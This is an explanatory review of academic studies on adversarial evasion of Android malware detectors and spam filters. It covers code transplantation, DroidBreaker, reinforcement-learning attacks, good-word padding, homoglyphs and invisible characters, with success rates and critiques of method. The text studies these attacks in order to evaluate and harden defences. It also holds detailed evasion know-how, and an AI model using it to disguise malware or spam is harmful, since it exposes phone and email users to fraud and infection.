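An Android app is a compressed archive that holds a manifest, code, and resources such as images and screen layouts. To alter an app, an attacker unpacks it, changes it, repacks it and signs it with a new certificate, because Android won't install an app without a valid signature. Any of these steps can fail, and an app that gets through all of them may still crash or stop doing harm when it runs. Reported evasion rates therefore depend on which of these failures the researchers checked for.

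### Moving code from a harmless app

Software transplantation copies a working piece of code from one program, the donor, into another, the host. Software engineers first used it to move useful functions between programs. In an attack on a detector, the donor is a benign app and the host is malware. The copied code gives the malware features that the detector associates with benign apps.

Pierazzi and colleagues begin with a feature that strongly lowers the detector's score, such as a component that occurs mostly in benign apps. They find a place in a donor's code that uses that feature, then trace forward to collect everything the code calls and backward to collect the statements that prepare the values it needs. The collected code, called a gadget, should contain everything it needs to fit into another app.

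A gadget that runs could interfere with the malware or show the user an unexpected screen, so Pierazzi and colleagues put each gadget behind one of the always-false conditions described earlier. They build each condition from a random logical formula with so many requirements that almost certainly no combination of values meets them all. No formula came out true in 100 million trials.

The attack ranks gadgets by how much each would lower the host app's score. Suppose a gadget has two benign features with weights of −0.8 and −0.5, and a side-effect feature with a weight of +0.4. It lowers the score of an app with none of these features by 0.9. If the host already has the first feature, the gadget lowers its score by only 0.1, so the attack tries other gadgets first. It selects gadgets until the predicted score counts as benign, inserts them all at once, and checks the finished app against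 the detector.

### Complete evasion, apart from the apps that failed

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest. The attacker had full knowledge of the two detectors, DREBIN and its hardened version, Sec-SVM.

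The apps were split into training and test sets at random rather than by date. Detectors make more mistakes on apps newer than those they were trained on, even without an attack, and a split by date would have made these mistakes hard to tell apart from the attack's effect. The random split also makes the attacker's task harder, because the detector was trained on malware from the same period as the test malware.

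The attack had a low-confidence version, which stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign, and a high-confidence version, which continued until the score was well within the normal range for benign apps. In both versions and against both detectors, every app the software managed to produce evaded detection.

This 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the transplantation software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues give the share of transplantations that finished without such errors. If these shares apply to all the malware that each detector had originally flagged, the losses are as follows:

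| Detector | Attack | Malicious apps flagged before the attack | Altered without tool errors | Lost to tool errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 560 |
| DREBIN | high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 800 |
| Sec-SVM | low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 805 |
| Sec-SVM | high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 1,097 |

The fourth column shows the success rate if the lost apps count as failed attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research tool, not to a limit on the attack, so an attacker with better software might avoid them. But the errors became more common when the attack had to add more features, so, at least with this software, the attacker loses more apps when evading the detector takes more changes.

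However, Sec-SVM misses more malware than DREBIN before any attack. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Sec-SVM missed 1,844 and DREBIN missed 622. Including the apps that evaded detection after the low-confidence attack, DREBIN missed about 91% of the malware and Sec-SVM missed about 86%.

Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that criminals could offer to alter malware as a service. They report the number of added features only as a distribution. When Scano and colleagues reran the attack with repaired software, it changed an average of 26.6 features to evade Sec-SVM and 20.7 to evade DREBIN. Both detectors used 10,000 features.

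### Installing an app and running it

Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each altered app on an emulator, a simulated phone. They call this a smoke test, which can reveal serious damage to an app but does not check everything the app can do.

The narrower smoke test that Scano and colleagues used never runs the app. Even a test that launches the app may miss damage to the malicious part, which often works without showing anything on the screen. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none had been tested by comparing the functions an app called before and after it was altered. Half of the attacks had public code, but the code for their functionality tests was never published.

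Their own runtime test has three steps:

1. It lists the system functions in the original app that matter for security or reveal its behaviour, such as those for storage, networking and communication between components.
2. It runs the original and the altered app on a real phone, using software that works through the buttons and menus in a fixed order, and records error messages and calls to the listed functions.
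3. It rejects the altered app if there is a fatal error, if code that should stay inactive has run, or if a listed function that the original called is missing from the altered app's record.

The test used a real phone because some malware behaves differently on an emulator and some apps lack the files needed to run on one. Each app ran for four minutes.

This test rejected many apps that the smoke test had passed:

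| Attack | Could be repackaged and installed | Ran without a fatal error | Also made the expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
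| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The first three rows are for Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. The original code produced only four apps from 100 for DREBIN and none for Sec-SVM, because the transplantation tool could not handle the always-false condition meant to guard the gadgets. After a small change to the condition, all 100 apps could be installed, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues tried would run. The tool had added unnecessary copies of parts of Android, some of them wrongly marked, and the phone rejected them when the app started.

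After a second repair removed these copies, all 50 apps ran, but fewer made the expected calls. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how many did both, 32 and 38.

The rerun doesn't prove that the apps from the original experiment were broken. Pierazzi and colleagues had started their apps on an emulator, while Scano and colleagues used a phone with Android 11, which Google released after the original experiment. Scano and colleagues also found that the attack's stability depended heavily on the versions of the software used to build the apps. Someone who ran the published code on newer systems without repairing it would have got very few apps, none of which worked.

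ADE, an attack from 2020, did worse. Scano and colleagues could not get it to produce any apps from their data, so they tested 50 apps that its developers had published, and 30 crashed. Some contained web addresses that ADE had put in places that cannot hold text, and others looked for components by names that ADE had changed in one part of the app but not in another.

The runtime test can still pass a broken app or fail a working one. It checks whether the altered app calls each function at least once, but not how often or in what order, so an app could pass after losing most of its activity if one call of each kind remained. The test also misses malicious behaviour that does not appear within four minutes. A working app can fail if its behaviour varies between runs, because this test, unlike *PhantomCall*'s for Windows programs, runs the original only once.

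### Adding and hiding single features

DroidBreaker, an attack by Scano and colleagues, makes much smaller changes than transplantation. It can add a single permission, component, web address or function call without copying the surrounding code from a donor app. It can also hide existing features, for example by renaming a component, encrypting a web address or calling a function indirectly.

Before the attack starts, DroidBreaker discards candidate changes that would stop the app from being rebuilt. It builds the app with all the candidates and, if the build fails, splits them into smaller groups until it finds the ones responsible. If each split halves the group, finding one faulty change among 1,000 takes about ten rounds. This process uses no detector queries.

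In the white-box experiment, DroidBreaker evaded both detectors for all 100 malicious apps, which the detectors had originally flagged. It changed an average of 1.0 features for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, so hiding a single incriminating feature was evidently often enough to evade DREBIN. Transplantation only adds code, so it can't hide incriminating features and has to outweigh them with many benign ones.

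The difference was even larger in the apps themselves. Transplantation changed an average of 913.5 components, such as permissions, function calls and web addresses, and increased file size by about 24%. DroidBreaker changed 8.6 components and increased file size by 0.17%.

Scano and colleagues also compared DroidBreaker with an idealised attack that changes any feature directly, without producing an app or causing side effects. DroidBreaker needed no more feature changes than this attack. Having to produce a real app did almost nothing to protect these two detectors, apart from the few cases where the altered app stopped working.

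In the runtime test, 46 of 50 apps passed. The changes may be more reliable than this pass rate implies, because two of the four apps that failed had protection against repackaging, and the recording tool could not reconstruct the calls of the other two. But the experiments excluded packed apps, which an attacker may find harder to alter.

The two groups disagree about what else an attack should achieve. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided hiding code because antivirus companies often treat hidden code as suspicious in itself, and they wanted the additions to survive clean-up and look natural to an analyst. Scano and colleagues do not consider surviving clean-up or looking natural to be strict requirements. They argue that no machine-learning malware detector yet performs these clean-up steps, that unreachable code is hard to identify reliably, and that nobody has tested whether transplanted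 code looks natural to analysts.

Their argument is reasonable for measuring how well existing detectors work, but it doesn't show how well DroidBreaker would work against a detector that adapts. Some of the components it adds are only manifest entries, marked as disabled and with no code behind them. A detector that ignored such entries would make these additions useless, though the attack could still hide features and add others.

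### Attacks that can see the score

In the black-box experiments, the attacker could see the detector's score and make 40 queries per app. DroidBreaker used up to six of these to test each kind of change separately, so it could concentrate on the most effective kinds. In one experiment, this first stage reduced the candidate changes from 14,418 to 3,080 on average. A genetic algorithm then searched for a combination that evaded detection.

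Scano and colleagues compared it with AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack that transplants components from benign apps. They also added two detectors, APIGraph and MaMaDroid. APIGraph groups functions that do similar things so it can recognise new versions of old behaviour, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls functions. Each percentage below comes from 100 malicious apps that the detector had originally flagged. To estimate how many apps evaded detection and still worked, Scano and colleagues multiplied each evasion rate by the share of apps that passed the runtime test.

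| Detector | Test apps from | DroidBreaker: evaded | DroidBreaker: evaded and worked | AdvDroidZero: evaded | AdvDroidZero: evaded and worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2018 | 94% | 86% | 84% | 48% |
| Sec-SVM | 2018 | 96% | 88% | 89% | 51% |
| APIGraph | 2018 | 95% | 87% | 70% | 40% |
| MaMaDroid | 2018 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 53% |
| DREBIN | 2020–2022 | 96% | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Sec-SVM | 2020–2022 | 95% | 87% | 33% | 19% |
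| APIGraph | 2020–2022 | 85% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

On the 2018 apps, the two attacks' evasion rates differ by only 7 to 25 percentage points, but the estimated gap grows to 37 to 47 points after adjusting for broken apps. AdvDroidZero is fairly strong when judged by evasion alone, but it works only about half the time when the altered apps must also function.

The corrected figures for AdvDroidZero may still be too high. Only 66 of its 100 apps passed the smoke test, but 42 of the 50 in the runtime test (84%) ran without a fatal error, so most of those 50 had probably already passed the smoke test. If the evasion rates also include apps that failed it, the share that works is closer to 0.66 × 0.56, or 37%. AdvDroidZero's corrected rate against DREBIN on the 2018 apps would then be about 31% instead of 48%.

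### Android antivirus engines

Scano and colleagues also used DroidBreaker against the roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, with ten queries per app, aiming to minimise the number of engines that flagged it.

Any altered app needs a new signature, which changes the file even if everything else stays the same. To measure this effect separately, the DroidBreaker experiment included copies of the 100 original apps that were re-signed but not otherwise altered. On average, 27% of engines (about 19) flagged the originals, 22% (about 15) flagged the re-signed copies and 13% (about 9) flagged the apps that DroidBreaker had altered.

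DroidBreaker cut detections roughly in half, but more than a third of the reduction came from re-signing the apps alone. This suggests that some engines recognise a known file or certificate without analysing what the app does.

An average of nine detections is also far from complete evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least four engines detected it. But a phone usually has only one antivirus product, so its owner's protection depends on whether that product detects the app. Scano and colleagues report that some major engines, including Avast's and Symantec's, missed most of the altered apps.

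### Attacks that see only the verdict

In practice, an attacker may learn only whether the detector flagged the app. *REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, studies this label-only setting with a limit of 20 queries per app. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on a surrogate detector. At each step, the agent either inserts another gadget or submits the app. Each insertion and each failed submission carries a small penalty, and a successful evasion earns a reward larger than the maximum total penalty. The agent thus learns which gadgets to insert and when to submit the app.

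The experiments combined seven classifiers, three sets of features and two training years, giving 42 kinds of detector. Each could serve as the surrogate or the target, so there were 42 × 42 = 1,764 pairs. In 42 of these, the surrogate differed from the target only in the apps it was trained on. The apps came from a collection of 224,965 published on Google Play between 2021 and 2024.

All attacks in the comparison saw only the target's verdict and, with one exception, chose from the same gadgets:

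| Attack strategy | Evaded, matched surrogate | Evaded, all 1,764 pairs | Average queries, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Bandit search adapted from MAB-Malware | 85.6% | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Greedy choice by score, as in the transplantation attack | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |

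The random strategy picked gadgets and query times at random, but skipped gadgets that would add nothing or conflict with earlier ones. It still evaded detection for 59.4% of apps, about three quarters of the trained agent's rate. Much of the evasion therefore came from the gadgets themselves and from having 20 attempts.

The choice of gadgets mattered more against DRMD, a detector that itself uses reinforcement learning, than against RAMDA, a neural network. With matched surrogates, randomly chosen gadgets evaded RAMDA for 82.6% of apps, and gadgets chosen by the trained agent did so for 99.9%. Against DRMD, the rates were 16.8% and 90.2%. A test with only randomly chosen gadgets would have made DRMD look much more robust than it is.

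The number of gadgets also mattered, but a larger set helps only an attacker whose search can use it effectively. In a smaller experiment with DREBIN's features and matched surrogates, the trained agent evaded detection for 95.5% of apps with the full set of gadgets and 76.6% with a reduced set of 662. AdvDroidZero did worse with the full set (34.7%) than with the reduced one (51.8%), which is why it was the exception in the main comparison.

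The comparison puts two older attacks, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, at a disadvantage. They were designed to follow the target's confidence score, but here they had to use the surrogate's. Their results apply to targets that return only a verdict, and they might do better against a target that also returns its score.

### When the surrogate differs from the target

The agent succeeded less often as the surrogate became less like the target, although training the surrogate on data from a different year made almost no difference. The success rate fell to 87.4% when only the type of classifier differed, to 78.8% when only the features differed, and to 73.0% when the classifier, the features and the training year all differed.

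A difference in features between the surrogate and the target hurts the attack more because the agent learns from the features it can observe. If the surrogate does not record web addresses, the agent cannot learn that adding one might help. An agent trained on a detailed set of features may also choose changes that a simpler target does not record.

*REPLICANT* also tested the more traditional approach of sending the target a finished app that already evades the surrogate. This worked for 43.3% of apps across all pairs, compared with 78.8% when the agent kept adapting the app to the target's verdicts. Part of the difference is that the finished app gets only one attempt, while the agent gets up to 20. But the agent overtook the traditional approach within three queries on average.

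### Which malware the rates leave out

For each feature set and each repetition of the experiment, *REPLICANT* used only malware that all seven classifiers had detected. This makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it leaves out a lot of malware. The detectors trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 63.8% of the unaltered malware from 2022, so the attack success rate applies to only a minority of the malware they would face.

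The results also depend on how many VirusTotal engines must flag an app for it to count as malicious. The main experiments required at least two. With a threshold of four, the detectors missed fewer malicious apps when there was no attack (46.9% of those from 2022), but the agent's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, and the success rate of random choice rose from 59.4% to 81.8%. *REPLICANT* attributes the increase to a larger set of test malware and to surrogates that resemble the targets more closely.

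The age of the detector had a similar effect. The agent evaded detection for 70.0% of malware from the year in which the target was trained, 78.7% from the following year and 95.4% from three years later. By then, the detectors already missed 95.0% of the unaltered malware, so an attacker would rarely need to alter anything.

### Computed features and working apps

*REPLICANT* measured these rates on modified feature vectors, without building the altered apps. It worked out in advance which features each gadget adds, then updated the app's feature vector whenever the agent chose a gadget and passed the new vector to the detector. The gadgets are real code from earlier transplantation work, and the system rejects combinations whose parts would conflict or that would exceed limits on added permissions and code. But *REPLICANT* reports no experiment that built, installed or ran an altered app.

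The rates therefore show how often the predicted vectors evade detection. The finished apps could have different vectors, as they did in Scano and colleagues' rerun of the older attack. For Sec-SVM, the predictions averaged 13.3 changed features per app, about half the number in the finished apps. Those apps still evaded detection, so such prediction errors do not necessarily defeat an attack.

Broken apps are the more serious problem. If the agent's apps kept working as often as the twice-repaired transplants, 78.8% evasion would mean 50% to 60% of apps both evade detection and work. If the building step also failed as often as it did for Pierazzi and colleagues, the range would be 37% to 54%. These figures are only illustrative, because the agent may insert more or less code than the older attack did.

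The comparison between strategies is more reliable than the rates themselves, since most of the attacks used the same gadgets. But a strategy that inserts more gadgets per app would probably break more apps, and the feature vectors do not show this breakage.

*REPLICANT* says its success rates depend on the set of changes and the dataset. Its training method, which the paper also uses to harden detectors, could work with other changes. DroidBreaker's would be an obvious choice, since 92% of the apps it altered passed the runtime test. The agent would have to train from scratch with these changes, and its current results do not predict how often it would then evade detection.

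## Which changes keep a spam message's meaning, and how often do they beat filters?

A spam message works if the recipient understands the offer and can act on it, for example by following a link or calling a number. The spammer can change everything else. Unlike malware, a message doesn't have to execute, so it can contain typing errors, odd spacing or an irrelevant paragraph and still work. But researchers can't run a message to confirm that it works, so they need another way to check its meaning.

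### How researchers check the meaning

One way to preserve a spam message's meaning is to set fixed rules for what can change. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) altered text messages and tested whether filters still caught them. They changed only words among the 500 most frequent keywords in their spam data, and limited misspellings to one character per keyword. They left web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged so that recipients could still act on the message. A limit on edit distance doesn't ensure this, because it counts one wrong digit in a phone number as a single substitution, the same as a harmless misspelling.

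Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings instead of characters. A language model converts each text into a vector, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2 \, \|v\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher has to choose a threshold above which two texts count as having the same meaning.

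Results that Salman and colleagues collected for a different purpose show how hard it is to choose a similarity threshold. For each of 913 recent scam texts from another collection, they found the most similar spam message in their own data. The similarity was above 0.5 for 93.3% of the texts and above 0.8 for 14.9%. Most of these pairs were separate messages on a similar theme. Two fake delivery notices can score above 0.5 even if they have different links and ask for different things, so that threshold would be much too lenient as a check on meaning.

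Words with opposite meanings, such as "cheap" and "expensive", can also have similar vectors because they often appear in the same contexts.

Asking people is the most direct way to check whether an altered message keeps its meaning, but it is too slow for a search that tries thousands of variants. Their answers also depend on the task, since someone asked to compare two texts will try harder to decipher a misspelled word than someone glancing at a phone. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) acknowledge in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* that it is difficult to verify whether an altered email is still spam.

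### Adding innocent words

A good-word attack leaves the original message unchanged and adds words that occur mostly in legitimate mail. The message still contains the full offer, although a very long addition could make it hard to find.

The attack is easiest to follow with a naive Bayes filter, which scores a message $X$ by the logarithm of the odds that it is spam:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid X)}{P(\text{legit} \mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

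The first term on the right is the log-odds before the filter reads the message, and the sum adds the words' log-ratios, as in Dalvi and colleagues' filter.

Suppose an advertisement scores +6.0, and the spammer knows some words with a weight of −0.75 each. Such a word is about 2.1 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam.

| Words added | Score | Odds that the message is spam |
|---|---|---|
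| 0 | +6.0 | 403 to 1 |
| 4 | +3.0 | 20 to 1 |
| 8 | 0 | even |
| 9 | −0.75 | about 1 to 2 |

The score reaches zero after eight additions and turns negative at the ninth, while the offer does not change. Many filters block a message only when the odds that it is spam are better than even, because blocking legitimate mail is a serious mistake. If this filter blocks only messages with odds above 9 to 1, a score of about 2.2, six additions are enough to get the message through.

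The attack works because the filter treats words as independent within each class. It adds up the nine small pieces of evidence whether or not the words form a sentence or relate to the advertisement.

Against some filters, an attacker can repeat one good word instead of adding nine different ones. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), POPFile counts every repetition of a word in a message, while SpamBayes and DSPAM ignore repetitions. In the example, repeating one good word nine times would lower the score to −0.75 if the filter counts repetitions, but only to +5.25 if it counts the word once.

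The number of words a spammer needs to add in practice depends on how strongly those words suggest legitimate mail. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied this using messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy filter learns its weights by fitting the labels directly. The test set contained 10,000 later messages sent to different users.

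Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to labelling errors. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
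|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | attack fails | attack fails |
| Common in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| By querying the filter | about 30 | about 30 |

The ranges cover four collections of English text: news articles, written English, spoken English and online discussions. Adding random words made messages look more like spam, because spammers already did this and the filters had learned to recognise it.

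A spammer who doesn't query the filter has to guess which words make it more likely to accept a message. Lowd and Meek estimated the number of guessed words from typical weights instead of counting how many altered messages got through, so the figures above 100 are approximate.

The querying attack needs only the filter's verdict. It starts with one spam message and one legitimate message and changes words one at a time until the verdict flips. This gives two messages that differ by a single word, one just above the spam threshold and one just below it. The spammer can then add a candidate word to the message just above the threshold and see whether the message gets through. Each candidate takes one query, and the list of words that succeed works for many messages.

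The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. The median spam message needs at least eight of the best possible words added to pass naive Bayes, while two might be enough to pass maximum entropy. A more accurate filter can be easier to evade if it relies heavily on a few words. Lowd and Meek's early results suggested that frequent retraining helps, especially when recent messages get extra weight. As spammers add good words, those words become more common in spam and lose their value.

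### What a change costs the spammer

The naive Bayes example treats every added word as free. The weighted cost that Lowd and Meek use for lost sales gives each change a price:

$$c(x', x^A) = \sum_i a_i \, |x'_i - x^A_i|$$

Here $x^A$ is the message the spammer would send if there were no filter, $x'$ is the altered message, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Suppose that removing the product's name costs 5 units in lost sales and adding an irrelevant word costs 0.1. Adding nine such words costs 0.9, so the spammer will pad the message and keep the name.

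*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) combines this formula with a limit on the number of queries and a limit on cost. If every evasive version exceeds the cost limit, the spammer sends the original, because an altered message that no longer sells is useless to the spammer.

Li and Vorobeychik note that the formula overestimates the cost of replacing one word with another that serves the same purpose. Replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features. If the formula assigns a cost of 4 to removing "money" and 0.1 to adding "cash", the total is 4.1, even though the message means the same to the reader. They call this kind of replacement "feature cross-substitution".

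Their cost function gives every word a class of acceptable substitutes, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a few letters, and counts the lowest-cost change within the class. They simulated letter substitutions on public staff email from Enron, an American energy company. Evasion had a much lower cost than the old formula implied, and the difference grew with class size. An attacker with a fixed cost limit can therefore evade the filter more often than the old formula predicts.

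Cross-substitution also weakens filters that use a short list of words. Designers often drop rare or redundant words to stop a filter from learning accidental patterns in its training data. Suppose a filter keeps "money", with a weight of +2.0, and drops "cash". A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" lowers the score by 2.0 without changing the message's meaning.

Li and Vorobeychik tested this with four kinds of classifier, keeping between 5 and 1,000 of 3,000 features from the Enron data. Classifiers generally needed more features to reach their lowest error when an attacker was present. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of a filter's errors.

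Li and Vorobeychik propose replacing each class of interchangeable words with a single feature. A filter with the feature "money or cash" gives a message the same score whichever of the two words it uses. They report that this made classifiers substantially harder to evade. But it protects only against substitutions the defender has listed, and a class that is too broad can merge words that provide different evidence about whether a message is spam.

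### Synonyms and misspellings in email

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested a wide range of changes on six neural networks. The four simpler ones were a dense network, a convolutional network, and two LSTMs (networks that process words in order), one with an added attention layer. The other two were transformers, including DistilBERT, which was trained on a large body of text before it was trained on spam. The researchers used three email collections and report the Enron results in most detail.

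The most effective method tested for choosing which words to alter scored each word by giving it alone to the LSTM filter and recording how strongly the filter associated it with spam. The attack altered the highest-scoring words in spam and the lowest-scoring words in legitimate mail. It selected 3% of the words, and for misspellings it changed 30% of the letters in each.

| Change | Does the offer survive? | Accuracy of the six filters |
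|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 97.2–99.1% |
| Replace words with antonyms | doubtful, can reverse a claim | 96.4–98.7% |
| Replace words with synonyms | usually | 93.8–97.4% |
| Swap neighbouring letters | often, if the word stays readable | 72.7–90.1% |
| Insert random letters | less often | 63.7–85.4% |
| Delete words | doubtful, key terms may disappear | 65.3–85.7% |
| Replace words with an unknown token | doubtful, leaves gaps in the text | 55.4–88.8% |

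The middle column is a judgement about the kind of change, since Hotoğlu and colleagues did not measure whether the messages kept their meaning. The changes that lowered accuracy most are also the most likely to ruin the message. Synonyms, which usually preserve the offer, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

The attack changed few words because many of the selected words had no synonym, so this result doesn't show that synonyms can't beat filters. A spammer who compared several substitutes and chose the one with the lowest score, as Li and Vorobeychik's attacker can, might do better.

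Which words the attack misspelled mattered more than how it misspelled them. Inserting letters lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 64.4% when the attack chose words by their individual spam scores, but accuracy stayed at about 96% with two other ways of choosing words. The LSTM itself produced the spam scores, which probably explains part of the difference.

These accuracy figures can't be converted directly into attack success rates because they combine spam with legitimate mail, and the attack altered both. A spammer has no reason to alter other people's legitimate mail, so some of the lost accuracy may come from changes that would never occur in practice.

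Hotoğlu and colleagues also added a legitimate sentence to each spam email, a modern form of the good-word attack. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 98% for five filters but fell to 59% for the convolutional network. The 59% may be an error, because the network's results for adding a legitimate sentence and for adding a spam sentence look swapped compared with the other filters' results. The LSTM with attention also has identical results for both. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on how much adding one legitimate sentence helps spam evade filters.

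The filters also could not use links, numbers or punctuation, because the researchers deleted them before training. A spammer could therefore keep the same link and phone number, which matter to the recipient, in every message without helping these filters detect it.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

A misspelling has a large effect on a filter that uses whole words. Suppose the +6.0 in the naive Bayes example comes from three spam keywords worth +2.0 each. If the spammer misspells one and the misspelling is new to the filter, the word adds nothing and the score falls to +4.0. Misspelling all three brings the score to zero, which would take eight added words. But the reader may notice the errors, and the filter can learn the new spellings once users report them.

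Homoglyphs and invisible characters change the sequence of character codes a filter receives without any visible error, so the recipient still reads the original message. A homoglyph is a character from another alphabet that looks like an ordinary letter, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a". An invisible character takes up no space on the screen.

Some checks on meaning work poorly for these changes. Edit distance counts every replaced character, although the reader can't see any difference. A message's embedding may also change a lot, because the embedding model gets the same unfamiliar character codes as the filter. A person looking at the screen is a better judge, unless the change affects the web address, where a look-alike letter would send the reader to a different site.

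The altered message also has to arrive intact. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending texts from one Android phone to another and to an iPhone, over both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor, with ten messages for each combination. Homoglyphs and invisible characters survived and displayed correctly. A third technique, which uses hidden codes to reverse the order of displayed text, failed because the sending app corrupted the codes, so the researchers excluded it from their realistic attacks. They used a single SIM card in one country, so other networks may treat these characters differently.

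They then tested three spam-filtering apps: Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone. They used a newly registered SIM card so that the sender's reputation would not affect the results, and checked by hand whether each app had marked a message as spam.

| Change to the spam | Detected by Mezo | Detected by SMS Shield | Detected by VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
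| Replace a keyword with a similar word | 72.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Insert a letter | 62.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Delete a letter | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Insert a space in a keyword | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Insert invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Use homoglyphs | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% |

These figures include spam that the apps missed before any changes, but they still set a lower limit on the attack success rate. Mezo detected 89.6% of the unaltered messages and 41.2% of the versions with homoglyphs, so at least 54% of the messages it first detected (48.4 of 89.6 percentage points) evaded it once altered. The true rate is higher if Mezo caught any homoglyph versions of messages it had originally missed. The minimum for homoglyphs is 46% for SMS Shield and 49% for VeroSMS. For similar words, the minimum is between 9% and 19%.

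The changes that a reader can't see were therefore the most effective, whereas in the email experiments the strongest attacks damaged the text. Replacing words was again the weakest attack. It is also the most likely to alter the meaning, because the substitutes were chosen by the similarity of their word vectors. It can't stay within the study's limit of one changed character per keyword either, since it replaces the whole word.

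Salman and colleagues also tested three online services that classify text, but only on unaltered messages. The services are general-purpose and were not built for text messages. SpamHunter detected 14.6% of the spam and OOPSpam 31.3%, so most spam got past each of them unaltered. Plino detected 83.4%, but it also flagged 65.0% of legitimate messages.

### Results depend on how a model reads text

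Salman and colleagues also downloaded 33 free spam models from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models. Of these, 11 ran, and seven classified more than 80% of the test messages correctly. Homoglyphs and invisible characters each reduced the detection rate of one of the seven, based on the language model RoBERTa, from 99.7% to 17.6%.

The 99.7% detection rate is surprisingly high, because the same model detected only 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages in the full test set. The attacked messages were supposed to be a random sample of 300 from that set, but a random sample would almost never differ so much. Some of the study's percentages are also impossible with 300 messages, though they would fit 392. Comparing altered and unaltered messages within the sample is still informative, but the detection rates may not apply to spam in general. The apps' rates for unaltered spam differ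 much less between the sample and the full test set.

A model based on BERT, another language model, caught more spam after some of the changes. Its detection rate rose from 78.3% to 89.0% when the attack inserted letters. A likely explanation is that it had learned to treat misspellings as a sign of spam, much as the Hotmail filters had learned to recognise random words.

Salman and colleagues trained seven more classifiers on their own data. Three classified messages by their words, ignoring order, and every change cut their detection rates from 62–77% to 7–18%. For these three, invisible characters and homoglyphs gave identical results, as one would expect if each change turns a known word into an unknown one.

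Their BERT model was much harder to fool. It detected 99.0% of the unaltered spam, at least 94% after each visible change, and 94.9% with invisible characters inserted. But homoglyphs reduced its detection rate to 41.3%. BERT splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, so it can often still recognise part of a misspelled word, but letters from another alphabet produce different pieces.

### Training on altered messages, and combining filters

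Salman and colleagues next retrained BERT with altered copies of 10% of the spam. When the copies included every kind of change, BERT's detection of spam containing homoglyphs rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. The share of legitimate messages it wrongly flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

The paper describes the altered copies as coming from the training data in one place and from the test data in another. If they came from the test data, some may have overlapped with the messages used to measure the improvement.

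The researchers also tested whether the protection carries over to unfamiliar changes. They trained another version on only two changes, inserted letters and invisible characters, and compared it with the version trained on every change.

| Change missing from the limited training | Original BERT | Limited training | Trained on every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
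| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The two retrained versions differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points on the other visible changes. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection against one change carries over almost completely to others in the same family, but much less to changes in character encoding.

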